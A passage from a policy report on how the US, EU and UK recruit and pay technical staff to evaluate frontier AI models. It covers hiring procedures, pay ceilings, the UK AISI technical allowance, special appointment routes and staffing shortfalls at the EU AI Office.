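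Until 2025, many agencies avoided this problem by asking applicants to rate themselves, often on a five-point scale, and ranking them by their scores. This method favors applicants who exaggerate. GovLoop reports an example from Margaret Weichert of OPM, about someone who had worked as a petrol station attendant and claimed to be qualified to manage the national petroleum reserve. An engineer who honestly rated herself three out of five could be ruled out before anyone who understood her work read her application.

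Ranking determines whom the manager may choose. From 2010, agencies sorted applicants into at least two categories, such as "best qualified" and "well qualified", and the manager picked from the top one. Veterans' preference moves eligible veterans up the ranking, and a manager cannot easily pass over a veteran for a similarly rated applicant. The preference is meant to reward service, but when applicants rated themselves, it could put an unqualified veteran who had overrated himself at the top of the list.

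The manager receives a list of candidates called a certificate, interviews people from it and makes a choice. The U.S. Digital Service's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot Final Report* (2019) put this phase at 37 days on average, longer than any other. The main problem was probably the quality of the lists. Managers often found nobody suitable on them, and only half of the USAJOBS postings for technical experts led to a hire, according to Federal News Network's *Agencies find higher quality candidates under new Digital Service, OPM hiring pilot*.

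If the manager picks her, the engineer gets a provisional offer and waits for a background check. Work on classified tests also requires a security clearance, which can add months. She has to decide whether to turn down other offers before this one is final. The government-wide average hiring time covers every kind of job, so it may understate the wait for someone like her.

### Letting experts screen the applicants

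The U.S. Digital Service, a team of technologists who helped federal agencies, worked with OPM in 2019 on a different way to screen applicants, using subject-matter experts who did the kind of work being hired for. The experts first met with human resources staff to agree on what a new employee would need to know from the first day. They then read résumés, looking at no more than two or three pages of work history, and interviewed promising applicants by telephone, usually twice. Human resources staff applied veterans' preference only after this screening, to the applicants who had passed.

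The pilots took place at the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of the Interior, both of which were hiring IT specialists:

| Department and method | Share of applicants found qualified | People qualified | People selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, usual process | 51% | 124 | 3 |
| Health, expert screening | 22% | 36 | 7 |
| Interior, usual process | 95% | 73 | 0 |
| Interior, expert screening | 11% | 25 | 13 |

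The experts rejected far more people, but managers hired more of those who were left. Managers also made their first choices 11 to 16 days after receiving the list. The comparison is rough because the Interior baseline is a single round of hiring and the Digital Service was assessing its own idea. The Digital Service also managed the projects itself, which probably accounts for some of the speed. But project management alone can't easily explain the rise from none selected out of 73 to 13 out of 25.

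Expert screening was slow at first. The health department took three and a half months to get from the advertisement to the list, but two agencies in the next round, with better software for reviewing résumés, took five and a half weeks. Screening also took a lot of the experts' time. A group of eight to ten experts could not review more than 100 to 200 applications, so both departments closed their advertisements on the second day, when they received their hundredth application. Closing so early favours people who apply quickly or hear about the job in advance, and it weakens the open competition that merit hiring is supposed to guarantee.

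The U.S. Digital Service's *Results* cover 17 rounds of hiring with this method. Of 6,450 applicants, 933 qualified, agencies selected 406, and 274 accepted, so about a third of those selected did not accept. That share was higher among data scientists, the group in these figures closest to AI evaluators. In a joint round to fill 62 vacancies at several agencies, 513 people applied, 107 qualified, and agencies selected 105, but only 50 accepted. The acceptance rate was even lower in a round for grants management specialists, where 41 were selected and 13 accepted. At the State Department, however, 76 foreign affairs officers were selected and 73 accepted.

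Expert screening had thus given agencies qualified data scientists to choose from, but agencies then had trouble getting them to accept offers. The figures do not include reasons for refusing. Pay is an obvious possible explanation for data scientists, who could work for many other employers, but it explains the grants specialists' refusals less well. Some people may also have found other work while they waited. Because several agencies shared one list, two of them may have selected the same person, which would make the loss of candidates look larger than it was.

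### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Congress wrote the idea behind the pilots into law in the Chance to Compete Act of December 2024. The act required OPM to plan a move from self-ratings to technical assessments, which test the skills a particular job requires. The Trump administration's Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025 went further by requiring agencies to stop ranking people by self-ratings immediately and to include at least one technical or alternative assessment in every competitive hire. The plan also replaced the ranking categories with a "rule of many", under which an agency sets a cutoff based on a score, a number of applicants or a share of applicants, and sends everyone who meets it to the hiring manager.

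These changes directly address the engineer's problem at the screening stage. Only about 20 percent of positions used competency-based assessments in 2024, and OPM wants to reach 100 percent in the 2027 fiscal year. OPM's *FY 2026 Annual Evaluation Plan* (2026) promised to assess how the Merit Hiring Plan was working, but it does not yet show whether the plan works.

OPM has also tried to get agencies to share the work of screening applicants. In *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans*, Kupor (2026) told agencies in July to reserve posts and money for technology staff, including AI specialists. He also set a target for agencies to make at least 60 percent of outside competitive hires from shared certificates, which are lists of already screened applicants that several agencies can use. OPM runs one such pool, Tech Force, and aimed for 1,000 hires from it by the end of March 2026, according to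 Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025).

Pooling saves time when many agencies need the same skills, but it suits AI evaluators less well. In the 2019 pilots, offices tried to share one general job description, but the experts insisted on adding skills for particular roles. A list of good data scientists may include nobody who has tested whether a model can help with cyberattacks. Kupor's target that at least a third of outside hires be early in their careers could also make it harder to staff a small testing unit, which needs people who have run evaluations before. But the target is government-wide, so a department could meet it with recruits elsewhere.

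The volume of applications remains a problem. FedScoop's *USDS pilot to hire data scientists at 10 agencies* reported that when ten agencies jointly advertised for data scientists, they reached their limit of 500 applicants in under 48 hours. In 2019, the Digital Service had considered using AI to read résumés but decided against it after Amazon and Google said their own attempts had reinforced existing bias. OPM now encourages agencies to use AI throughout the hiring process, according to Edwards (2026) in *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring Process*. Today's models read far better than the tools of 2019, but an agency would still need to check which applicants the models reject.

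Other parts of the reform are in tension with the purpose of merit hiring. The Merit Hiring Plan required advertisements for all but the most junior posts to include four essay questions, one of which asks how the applicant would advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. Civil servants have to carry out an elected government's policies, so there is some reason to ask about them. But applicants must pick one or two policies that matter to them, and a manager could easily treat the answers as a test of loyalty. Someone who wants to be able to report unwelcome findings about AI models to the White House might reasonably be unsure how to answer.

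An October 2025 executive order added a further step by requiring each agency to have a strategic hiring committee approve every vacancy, except for posts in national security, immigration enforcement and public safety. OPM's *Guidance on Executive Order 14356, Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring* says that most of the committee's members should be non-career appointees, in practice political ones. The committee doesn't choose who fills the posts it approves, so the competition for them can still be fair. However, it could leave a testing unit short of staff by refusing to approve its vacancies.

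### The EU AI Office

In May 2024, the European Commission expected the EU AI Office to start work that June with more than 140 staff (Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024)). In the autumn of 2025, the office had just over 125 and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to about 160, but in July 2026 the office had 145.

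Not all of these people supervise AI companies, because the office also has other work, such as promoting research and innovation. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two enforcement units, one for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety, had 71 people between them at the start of August. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the safety unit at 36 people, while Commissioner Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that it had over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds. The unit still had about 40 in October, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, citing the New York Times.

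Senior posts were particularly slow to fill. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser post closed in December 2024, but the following autumn the office still had neither a lead scientific adviser nor a head of its safety unit. By August 2026, it had a chief scientific adviser, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate. The office did attract good people to less senior posts. Its safety unit recruited from Google, Oxford and UK AISI, and two hiring rounds in 2024 brought in 27 technology specialists.

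In the latest hiring round, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites technologists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals to express interest in about 40 contract posts. It lists ten kinds of technologist, including people who evaluate models, study loss of control or understand AI chips. These roles are a good match for the skills the work requires.

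Candidates had to fill in a form by 8 September 2026 and register in the EU's personnel selection database. When a post opens, the Commission searches its records for the best matches, who may have to take a multiple-choice test and attend an interview. Neither guarantees an offer. The posts will open during 2027, if the EU budget allows, so someone who applied in August 2026 could wait up to 16 months for a one-year contract, renewable up to six years in total. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported on 31 July that the office was expanding by 38 people, which sounds more immediate, but these may well be largely the same posts.

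Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while their applications were pending. Uuk is not a neutral source, since his institute campaigns for stronger AI safety rules and helps to fund Transformer's publisher, but his account is plausible because AI companies also want to hire these candidates.

Candidates must also be EU citizens and know two of the EU's official languages. An experienced evaluator from Dublin who spoke only English would be ineligible, and so would anyone at UK AISI with only a British passport. The citizenship rule is understandable because these officials may see companies' source code and investigate foreign firms. The United States generally applies a similar rule to its competitive service. But UK AISI advertises that it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, so a government can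 evidently do this kind of work without a blanket restriction.

Pressure to balance the 27 nationalities is harder to document. Transformer reported that it had slowed hiring, but András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any formal rule required such a balance and suspected an unspoken political wish. When the European Commission (2026) advertised for a legal officer in the AI Office, it encouraged applications from nationals of 14 countries underrepresented on its staff, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, but said that no posts were reserved and that selection would be strictly on merit. Such encouragement should widen the pool of applicants. It would delay hiring only if managers held back good candidates to wait for someone of another nationality, and there is little public evidence on how often they do.

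The office seems to know that recruitment is a weakness. The European Commission's (2026) advertisement for an administrative assistant to help with enforcement listed supporting the recruitment strategy as a possible key task.

### How many people Europe needs

Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks repeated the figure in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued in December 2024 for at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone.

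The safety unit's 40 people are a quarter of the target of 160, but lawyers in the compliance unit also work on general-purpose models. The two units together have 71 people, or about 111 if the Commission fills all 40 new posts and nobody leaves. These totals are too high, because the compliance unit also deals with other parts of the AI Act. Supervisory staff, as Pour Demain defines them, probably number between 40 and 71.

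Analysts can estimate a regulator's staffing needs by adding up its work or by comparing it with similar bodies. Under the first method, if ten developers each release four important models a year, and a team of five needs six weeks to evaluate each model, the evaluations take 1,200 weeks of work. That requires about 27 full-time evaluators working 44 weeks a year. If each evaluation takes 12 weeks, the regulator needs 55. It would also need people to read companies' documents, investigate incidents and defend decisions in court. The total depends heavily on how many models the regulator examines and how deeply, so a precise figure such as 160 is best read as a judgement about how ambitious enforcement should be.

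Comparing the AI Office with other bodies has the advantage of using real organisations. UK AISI had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, and it has no law to enforce. But it does far more research than a regulator has to, so its size does not show how many staff the AI Office needs. Such estimates also call for caution because most of the people who publish them want stronger enforcement. Even so, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the office wanted 53 more people to take on additional enforcement work, so it evidently thought it had too few staff.

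Even less is known about the national authorities. There seems to be no public count of how many meet their staffing duty under Article 70(3). The available figures only cover whether governments have named an authority. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline. A country can quickly name an authority by adding AI to an existing regulator's duties, but that regulator may not then hire anyone who understands AI. The Commission could publish staff numbers for each authority to show whether this hiring is happening.

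### Two British units under one rule

British law requires the civil service to select people on merit, after fair and open competition. With limited exceptions, departments advertise posts publicly, judge every candidate against the same criteria and appoint the best one. The independent Civil Service Commission oversees the rule.

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for the civil service, had trouble hiring under this system. Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025), relaying a Financial Times investigation, reports that the unit spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025. Its parent department said in response to a freedom of information request that the underspend was "primarily driven by delays in recruitment". The unit had 46 employees that June, fewer than the 70 a minister had promised in February 2024.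 The department later said it did not recognise the claims about hiring problems, but that finding the best people can take time.

Unspent salaries explain only a small part of the £7 million underspend. At the unit's average salary, another 24 people would have cost about £1.6 million a year, or somewhat more with pensions and taxes. The department's explanation is sufficient only if the staff shortage also delayed other spending, such as contracts and computing. That is plausible for a unit that builds software, though weak planning could have contributed too.

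UK AISI belongs to the same department and follows the same rule, yet it grew to around 250 people in less than two years. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that ministers had set it up to avoid much of the usual bureaucracy. It also started with £100 million, over twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, and could pay more than normal civil service salaries. A government can therefore hire AI specialists quickly under a merit rule, but this comparison doesn't show how much lighter procedure and money each contributed to AISI's success.

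### Is procedure really the problem?

Some observers think budgets, location and a shortage of talent matter more than procedure. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that very few AI experts had European nationality, and that many of them moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. On this view, the AI Office would struggle to recruit even if its hiring process were much faster.

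If money were the main limit on hiring, an office would have few vacancies and no unspent budget. If talent were scarce, hardly any qualified people would apply for the vacancies. If procedure were to blame, good candidates would apply and then give up, or managers would never see their names.

CAISSI fits the budget explanation best, since it has no vacancies. The Incubator does not fit it at all, because it had £7 million left over. It also doesn't seem to have lacked interest, since some recently advertised posts attracted nearly 250 applications, though that figure doesn't show how many were good. Procedure is the most likely explanation for the Incubator, and the department's answer supports this.

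Qualified data scientists were available to US agencies, which found 107 of them among applicants who had responded within two days. Hiring procedures had kept managers from finding such people until experts began screening applicants, and even then half of those selected did not join. This evidence may not apply to specialists in frontier models, who are much rarer and whom AI companies pursue harder.

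The AI Office has all of these problems. It left senior posts empty for many months after advertising them, and it missed its plan for the end of 2025. A small budget doesn't fully explain either failure. But the number of posts for 2027 does depend on the budget, and even instant hiring would leave the two enforcement units well short of 160 staff. The citizenship rule is a procedural obstacle that also shrinks the talent pool.

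Changing that rule or finding money for more posts would require political agreement. But the Commission could shorten the wait on its own by testing and interviewing the best candidates for the 2027 posts before the budget is settled, then making offers the day the money arrives.

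## Pay limits and special routes into government

An early offer works only if the candidate can accept the salary. Most governments pay by grade, and a single grade may cover economists, press officers and engineers, so an agency cannot easily pay more to the few people AI companies also want to hire. Some agencies have found lawful ways around the pay scale, the hiring rules or both.

### What the employers offer

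In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its work on severe risks from its models, at $555,000 a year plus shares. Six months later, the British government's advertisement for someone to run the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), *Director AISI*, offered £100,000 to £162,500. The jobs differ, since the AISI director is responsible for policy, national security and operations while an equal co-leader runs the research. But both require someone who can judge how dangerous a frontier model is. At any recent exchange rate, the British maximum was less than half of OpenAI's salary.

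| Employer and post | Yearly pay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | $555,000 plus shares | December 2025 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, research engineers | Often above $300,000 plus shares | 2025 |
| UK AISI, director | £100,000–£162,500 | June 2026 |
| UK AISI, engineers and scientists | Mostly £65,000–£145,000 | September 2026 |
| CAISSI, most staff | Salary of at most $197,200 | 2026 |
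| EU AI Office, contract staff with degrees | From roughly €50,000 before allowances | 2026 |

The CAISSI figure is a legal maximum because the unit has no vacancies, and so no current offers to compare. The European figure understates how well EU staff are paid. They pay a tax to the EU instead of national income tax, most of those who move to Brussels from abroad get an extra 16 percent, and experienced recruits start on higher salaries. Public pensions are also generous. Even with these benefits, the pay is far below what the companies offer, especially for someone whose shares might multiply in value.

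### The American ceiling

Most white-collar federal employees earn a salary set by the General Schedule, a government-wide pay scale of 15 grades, plus an addition that depends on local wages. By law, the total cannot exceed the salary of a Level IV official on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees, which is the $197,200 in the table. NIST has its own, broader pay bands, which give managers more freedom over starting salaries, but the ceiling still applies. The ceiling affects more people in San Francisco, where the local addition is the highest in the country. CAISSI, then called CAISI, listed an office there in December 2025.

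An agency can lawfully pay more than the salary ceiling in several ways. One is a recruitment or retention incentive of up to 25 percent of salary, or more if OPM agrees. For someone at the ceiling, 25 percent adds $49,300, bringing pay to $246,500. A second limit applies to the total of most kinds of pay in a calendar year. It was $253,100 in 2026, and the agency must hold back anything above it until the following year.

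Certain senior scientific posts can pay up to $228,000. For a critical post that needs extremely rare expertise, OPM can approve a salary of up to $253,100, and the president can approve more. The law allows only 800 of these critical posts across the government.

An agency willing to seek pay exceptions could therefore offer a leading evaluator about $250,000. That is less than many company salaries but might be enough for someone who already wanted the job. Each exception needs a written case and a senior official willing to sign it. At CAISI, money may be the tighter limit. If each employee cost $250,000 a year including benefits, the unit's entire $10 million budget would pay for 40 people, or 20 at $500,000 each, with nothing left for computing.

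### The British technical allowance

UK AISI pays more than its pay scale allows by adding a technical allowance to the base salary. AI Security Institute's *Senior Full Stack Software Engineer*, an advert from September 2025, lists seniority levels 3 to 7. At level 5, the base salary was £55,805 and the technical allowance was £49,195 to £59,195, so about half of the £105,000 to £115,000 total was the allowance. The allowance is effectively ordinary pay, and AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* tells applicants they can spend it as they like.

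The allowance lets UK AISI pay an engineer for a scarce skill without promoting her to a management grade or raising pay for everyone in her current grade. The civil service has a special pay framework for digital staff, but UK AISI puts these jobs outside it because they require deep expertise in frontier AI. The allowance also saves on pensions, since the employer contributes 28.97 percent of base salary and nothing on the allowance.

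By July 2026, the base salaries had risen, as AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* shows. The totals had not. AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, which closed to applicants on 30 September, had the same figures:

| Level | Total, 2025 and 2026 | Base, 2025 | Base, 2026 | Allowance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
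| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

At level 5, base salary rose by £5,815, or 10 percent, but the allowance fell by the same amount. A new engineer therefore gained only a larger pension contribution, worth about £1,700 a year. After inflation, the institute's offer to specialists got worse.

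Ordinary civil servants probably benefited more from the change. If the base follows the department's normal pay scale, as seems likely, a policy adviser on the same grade got the 10 percent in cash. The adviser still earns far less than the engineer, whose pay was 88 to 106 percent above the base in 2025 and 70 to 87 percent above it in 2026. Some engineers also earn more than their managers, since level 5 starts £5,000 above the bottom of the director's range.

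The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evidently does not think it has solved the problem. Its job advert *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* is for someone to work on technical allowances, unusual pay cases and retention, which it describes as top priorities for the institute's leaders. The post pays £44,620 with no allowance, at least £20,000 less than the most junior engineer gets.

### Hiring without open competition

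UK AISI used more than pay to recruit its specialists. It is also allowed to make some appointments without the fair and open competition that British law normally requires, so its growth is weaker evidence that ordinary merit hiring works.

Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the Civil Service Commission exempt appointments from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten categories, including temporary appointments, secondments (loans of staff from other employers) and highly specialist skills. Departments can make many temporary appointments themselves, for up to two years, but they need the Commission's approval in advance if the salary reaches the minimum for a director, which was £100,000 in the June advert. A level 5 engineer's salary is above that threshold, even for a role with no management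 duties.

Asking permission for each engineer would have been slow. In 2024, UK AISI told the Civil Service Commission that the people it wanted to hire were used to starting work within a week of applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The department argued in its business case that the team had to work quickly towards an urgent goal and that the rest of government lacked the skills the team needed.

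The Commission responded by piloting class approvals, which let a department make several exceptional appointments, under agreed conditions, before it knows whom it will appoint. (A bulk approval is similar but covers people the department has already named.) UK AISI's conditions specified the types of role and how it had to assess candidates, including technical and behavioural interviews. The institute had to report on its appointments, and the Commission monitored its compliance. The Commission was satisfied with the results, so it raised the number of exceptions the department could make.

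The Civil Service Commission also publishes the names, job titles and contract lengths of the best-paid appointees. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 33 people whom departments reported between April and October 2025. Fifteen went to UK AISI, all for 24 months. They included the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer, engineers and scientists. The other 18 were all on secondment, including 12 lawyers at the competition regulator and four academics at the Foreign Office.

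The Commission has since extended the approach to other organisations. It issued ten class approvals in the year to March 2025 (Civil Service Commission, 2025). One allowed the Ministry of Defence to take in Australians for up to five years to learn how to build and run nuclear-powered submarines. Another covered digital specialists on loan to a unit in the Cabinet Office. These examples suggest that class approvals are useful outside AI, but most of the known cases are loans, and UK AISI is unusual in using them to hire its own staff.

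It is unclear how much of the institute's growth depended on exceptions. Fifteen senior recruits in about half a year is a lot for a body with roughly 100 technical staff, and the list leaves out anyone who is paid less than a director or whose name is confidential. The September 2025 advert included a promise to recruit on merit through fair and open competition. The director's advert also includes it, but the two 2026 adverts for engineers do not. This omission may mean that exceptions have become the normal route for engineers, but it is weak evidence.

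The institute still compares candidates. It advertises these jobs publicly, and applicants can face a screening call, a research interview, a technical test, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders. That process is unlikely to finish within a week. The exception mainly removes the formal procedure around the assessment, such as the requirement to appoint strictly in order of merit.

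Even after being hired, an expert may not be able to do all of the work. According to the institute's careers page, security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the figure in the July advert was five. As Wallich told GovInsider, this can stop foreign experts from sharing what they know in classified settings. Someone who moves to the UK on a two-year contract might be due to leave by the time she qualifies.

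### How large UK AISI has become

When the taskforce that became UK AISI started in June 2023, its department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher. The institute reported more than 30 technical staff in May 2024. By August 2025 it had about 90 technical staff out of roughly 250, and in June 2026 the director's advert listed over 100 technical staff and about 200 people in total.

The last two totals are difficult to reconcile. The institute may have shrunk by 50 people while still recruiting engineers, perhaps because policy or support staff moved elsewhere in the department. Or the larger figure may have included contractors and people on loan who were not counted in the advert. The advert's total does include policy, operations and national security staff as well as researchers. Either way, the technical team grew slowly after August 2025, by perhaps 10 or 20 people in ten months.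 The rapid growth came earlier, when the institute was new and had few people to replace.

### American routes around the standard process

US agencies have more special routes than British departments, but most of them speed up hiring without raising pay:

| Route | What it changes | Usual length | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | No ranking of applicants or veterans' preference | Permanent or temporary | Agency, under the ceiling |
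| Excepted service | Different rules from the standard competition | Varies | Agency, usually under the ceiling |
| Term appointment | The job has an end date | Up to four years | Agency, under the ceiling |
| Loan from a university or nonprofit | The expert keeps her own employer | Two years, extendable to four | Home employer, agency or both |
| Fellowship | An outside body often selects the candidates | One or two years | Agency or outside funder |

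Direct hire is the simplest special route. OPM can allow it where there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. The agency still advertises the job, but it can appoint a qualified person as soon as it finds one. This would have helped the AI evaluator whose application stalled at the ranking stage. She would still need a security clearance, and someone who understands AI would still have to decide whether she is qualified.

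Agencies can combine some of these routes. For example, they can make a term appointment through direct hire or the excepted service. Schedule A, one part of the excepted service, covers jobs for which the usual methods of examining applicants are impractical.

Borrowing staff is the best way around the pay ceiling. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a professor can work at an agency while her university continues to pay her salary, which may be well above $197,200. The agency can reimburse the university for some or all of the cost. The law covers universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some nonprofits, but not AI companies. A nonprofit that pays the whole salary saves the agency money, though it may have its own views on AI policy.

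Fellowships are another route into government. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in government since the 1970s. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which relies on philanthropic funding, places people who specialise in emerging technology. A fellowship of a year or two gives a scientist enough time to learn how an agency works and decide whether to stay, but a fellow may have little experience of testing models and no signing authority.

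In December 2025, CAISI invited experts to register interest in joining through federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements or collaborations with nonprofits, but nine months later it was not hiring. Special routes only help an agency that has a position to fill, or at least a desk and a computing budget.

### The hiring surge of 2023 and 2024

Biden's October 2023 order on AI called for a surge of AI talent into government. At the end of that year, OPM authorised direct hire for four kinds of AI job. Federal News Network's *New direct hire authority aims to assist agencies with AI talent surge* reports that the authority covered permanent and temporary posts at certain grades nationwide. Agencies had to send OPM quarterly reports identifying each person hired this way, according to MeriTalk's *OPM authorizes direct hire authority for AI roles*, and OPM could change or end the authority.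 OPM also approved some Schedule A appointments.

By July 2024, the White House had counted more than 200 hires. The total included people in supporting roles and people hired through existing fellowship programmes, so it doesn't show how many could judge the risks of an AI system. Across the government's dozens of agencies, it also averaged only a few people each.

Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The following month, agencies dismissed thousands of employees who were still on probation, which usually lasts one year in the competitive service and often two in the excepted service. People hired in the surge were therefore among the easiest to remove. The White House turned the U.S. Digital Service into the U.S. DOGE Service, which dismissed dozens of its staff. Another 21 resigned together. In March, the General Services Administration closed 18F, its team of technologists.

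There seems to be no public count of how many of the 200 remain. Some may have kept their jobs, particularly those who moved into permanent posts early. But the government lost technical staff it had recently worked to recruit, and by the end of 2025 it was recruiting again.

### Tech Force

Tech Force, OPM's shared pool of candidates, recruits mainly early-career technologists for two-year stints. OPM launched it in December 2025, advertising salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. That is high for the federal government, and the top of that range is close to the pay ceiling.

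Tech Force fell behind its goal of 1,000 people by the end of March 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). OPM began putting candidates forward to agencies only around April. By May, agencies had hired about 200 people, but just ten had started work. The number at work rose to about 60 in June and 500 by 17 November. An OPM spokesperson said the programme would still reach its goal.

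Only ten of the 200 people hired were at work, which shows that central screening moved part of the delay to a later stage. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, complained that new hires took too long to start. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's programme for approving cloud services, wrote publicly in August that veterans' preference had made hiring through Tech Force difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave over the post, which may discourage other officials from reporting problems with Tech Force.

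Kupor described the 500 as engineers. OPM has not published how many of them evaluate AI systems or review safeguards, but given the programme's purpose, most probably build or modernise software. A few may also test the systems they build, but that is different from independently judging the risks. If even 2 percent of them evaluated frontier models, that would be ten people, a large addition to a unit with CAISI's budget.

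Kupor has said that OPM plans more recruitment drives for particular departments, like the one it started for NASA in March. A similar drive for AI evaluators would avoid the drawbacks of a general pool.

### What critics fear

Special routes into government weaken protection against patronage. This was debated in Britain in the summer of 2024, when the press reported that the new Labour government had brought people with party ties, including a donor, into the civil service without open competition.

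The Civil Service Commission reviewed the exceptions that departments had made on their own authority that July and August. There were fewer than usual for a two-month period, and the Commission was largely satisfied with how departments handled them. But it found that some appointments lacked a full justification or a good reason for their length, and it made six recommendations. When it followed up in December 2025, about half of the organisations had implemented them fully and the rest partially.

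The Commission's record gives some reason to doubt that it is strict. It considered 461 requests for exceptions in the year to March 2025 and refused eight. Of the 126 requests for new appointments at a director's salary or above, it approved 114 in full and 12 in part. Departments may drop weak cases after talking to the Commission, so the low refusal rate does not prove that it would approve any request. Owen (2025), in *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends*, counted 442 cases between January and November 2025, slightly fewer than in the same months of 2024, so class approvals have not led to a surge in individual requests.

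With class approvals, the Commission checks the method of selection but does not approve each person beforehand. Publishing names lets journalists check whether, for example, a new head of testing has worked in testing before. This works less well for junior staff, whose names the Commission does not publish. The Commission also audits departments. In 2024–25 it rated UK AISI's parent department "fair", the second-highest of four grades, which is respectable but still leaves reason for scrutiny.

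Short contracts also reduce the amount of work a team can do, because staff leave more often. Suppose that everyone on a testing team leaves after two years, that each post then stays empty for three months, and that a newcomer needs three months to become useful. The team gets 21 months of full work out of every 27, or 78 percent. With four-year contracts, it would get 45 out of 51, or 88 percent. The team also loses knowledge when people leave, such as why it abandoned an earlier test or which developer tends to answer questions late.

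Exceptional appointments can be extended beyond two years. The Commission received 49 requests to extend those at a director's salary or above, approved 41 in full and refused two. Departments can also make a temporary appointee permanent through a fair, merit-based process that the Commission has approved. Some specialists would never accept a permanent job, so a short contract may be the only way to hire them. Short contracts do the most harm when a whole team has them and they end at about the same time. An agency could make its permanent staff responsible for records and methods, and use short contracts for specialists whose knowledge will soon be out of date anyway.

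Unequal pay may be the hardest objection to answer. Evaluations need lawyers, policy advisers and operations staff as well as engineers, and the evidence from American purchasing offices suggested that cooperation matters most to an office's competence. A lawyer who earns little more than half as much as the engineer they work with may cooperate less willingly, or leave. Some lawyers also have better offers elsewhere, which weakens the usual argument for paying engineers more.

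UK AISI could afford to pay its own staff more equally. Giving the smallest level 5 allowance to 100 other staff would cost about £4.3 million a year. But extending it to half a million civil servants would cost nearly £22 billion, and neighbouring teams in the department could fairly complain if the institute's policy advisers got it and they did not. A more modest remedy would be to pay allowances for any scarce skill that an evaluation depends on, including legal and biological expertise, and to publish the criteria.

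### Pay, speed or mission

UK AISI's mission may have contributed as much to its growth as its pay and lighter procedure did. The institute has recruited people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, many of whom could presumably have earned more by staying, which suggests that mission matters a good deal to some specialists. The institute appeals to this motive in its adverts, promising direct influence on how governments handle frontier AI, early access to models, and research without pressure to ship a product.

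Those who joined are a self-selected group, though, and nobody has counted the people who wanted to work there but could not afford to or were put off by the pay. The institute's leaders must think pay matters, since they have made it one of their top priorities.

The best experimental evidence on pay comes from a very different job, community development work in poor areas of Mexico. When the Mexican government was recruiting agents for this work in 2011, the economists Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi randomly varied the advertised salary between recruitment sites, with some offering 5,000 pesos a month and others 3,750. The higher salary attracted applicants who scored better on intelligence tests and had earned more before, and they were no less motivated by public service. It also raised the share of people who accepted an offer by about 15 percentage points.

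The experiment is useful evidence against the idea that better pay fills government with people who care only about money. But the higher salary was a third above the lower one, and both were realistic for the applicants. A government that raises an evaluator's pay by a third might still offer half of what a company would. The experiment cannot show whether a raise has much effect when the gap stays that wide.

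The evidence on hiring speed is mostly indirect. Some candidates for the EU AI Office reportedly took other jobs while they waited, and for months Tech Force had hired far more people than had started work. Both cases suggest that agencies lose people through delay, or at least waste their time. The U.S. Digital Service's pilots made selection quicker, but still only half of the chosen data scientists accepted. Faster selection gives an agency the chance to make an offer, but the offer also has to be good enough to accept.

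Agencies could ask everyone who turns down an offer what they chose instead, how much it paid and when they decided. A few dozen honest answers would show whether to spend extra money on raising salaries or on shortening the hiring process.

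## Relying on experts outside government

A specialist who turns down a government job may still be willing to advise the government from outside. An agency could hire her firm, appoint her to an advisory panel or read her published reports. The government could also get AI developers to pay her to inspect them. If one of these arrangements worked well enough, agencies would not have to compete for her with salaries they cannot afford.

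Relying on outside experts has considerable advantages. An agency that buys one AI system every two years has little for a full-time evaluator to do between purchases. An outside evaluator with many clients tests more systems and has more reason to keep up with new models. She also doesn't report to a minister who hopes for a particular answer, although her clients may hope for one too.

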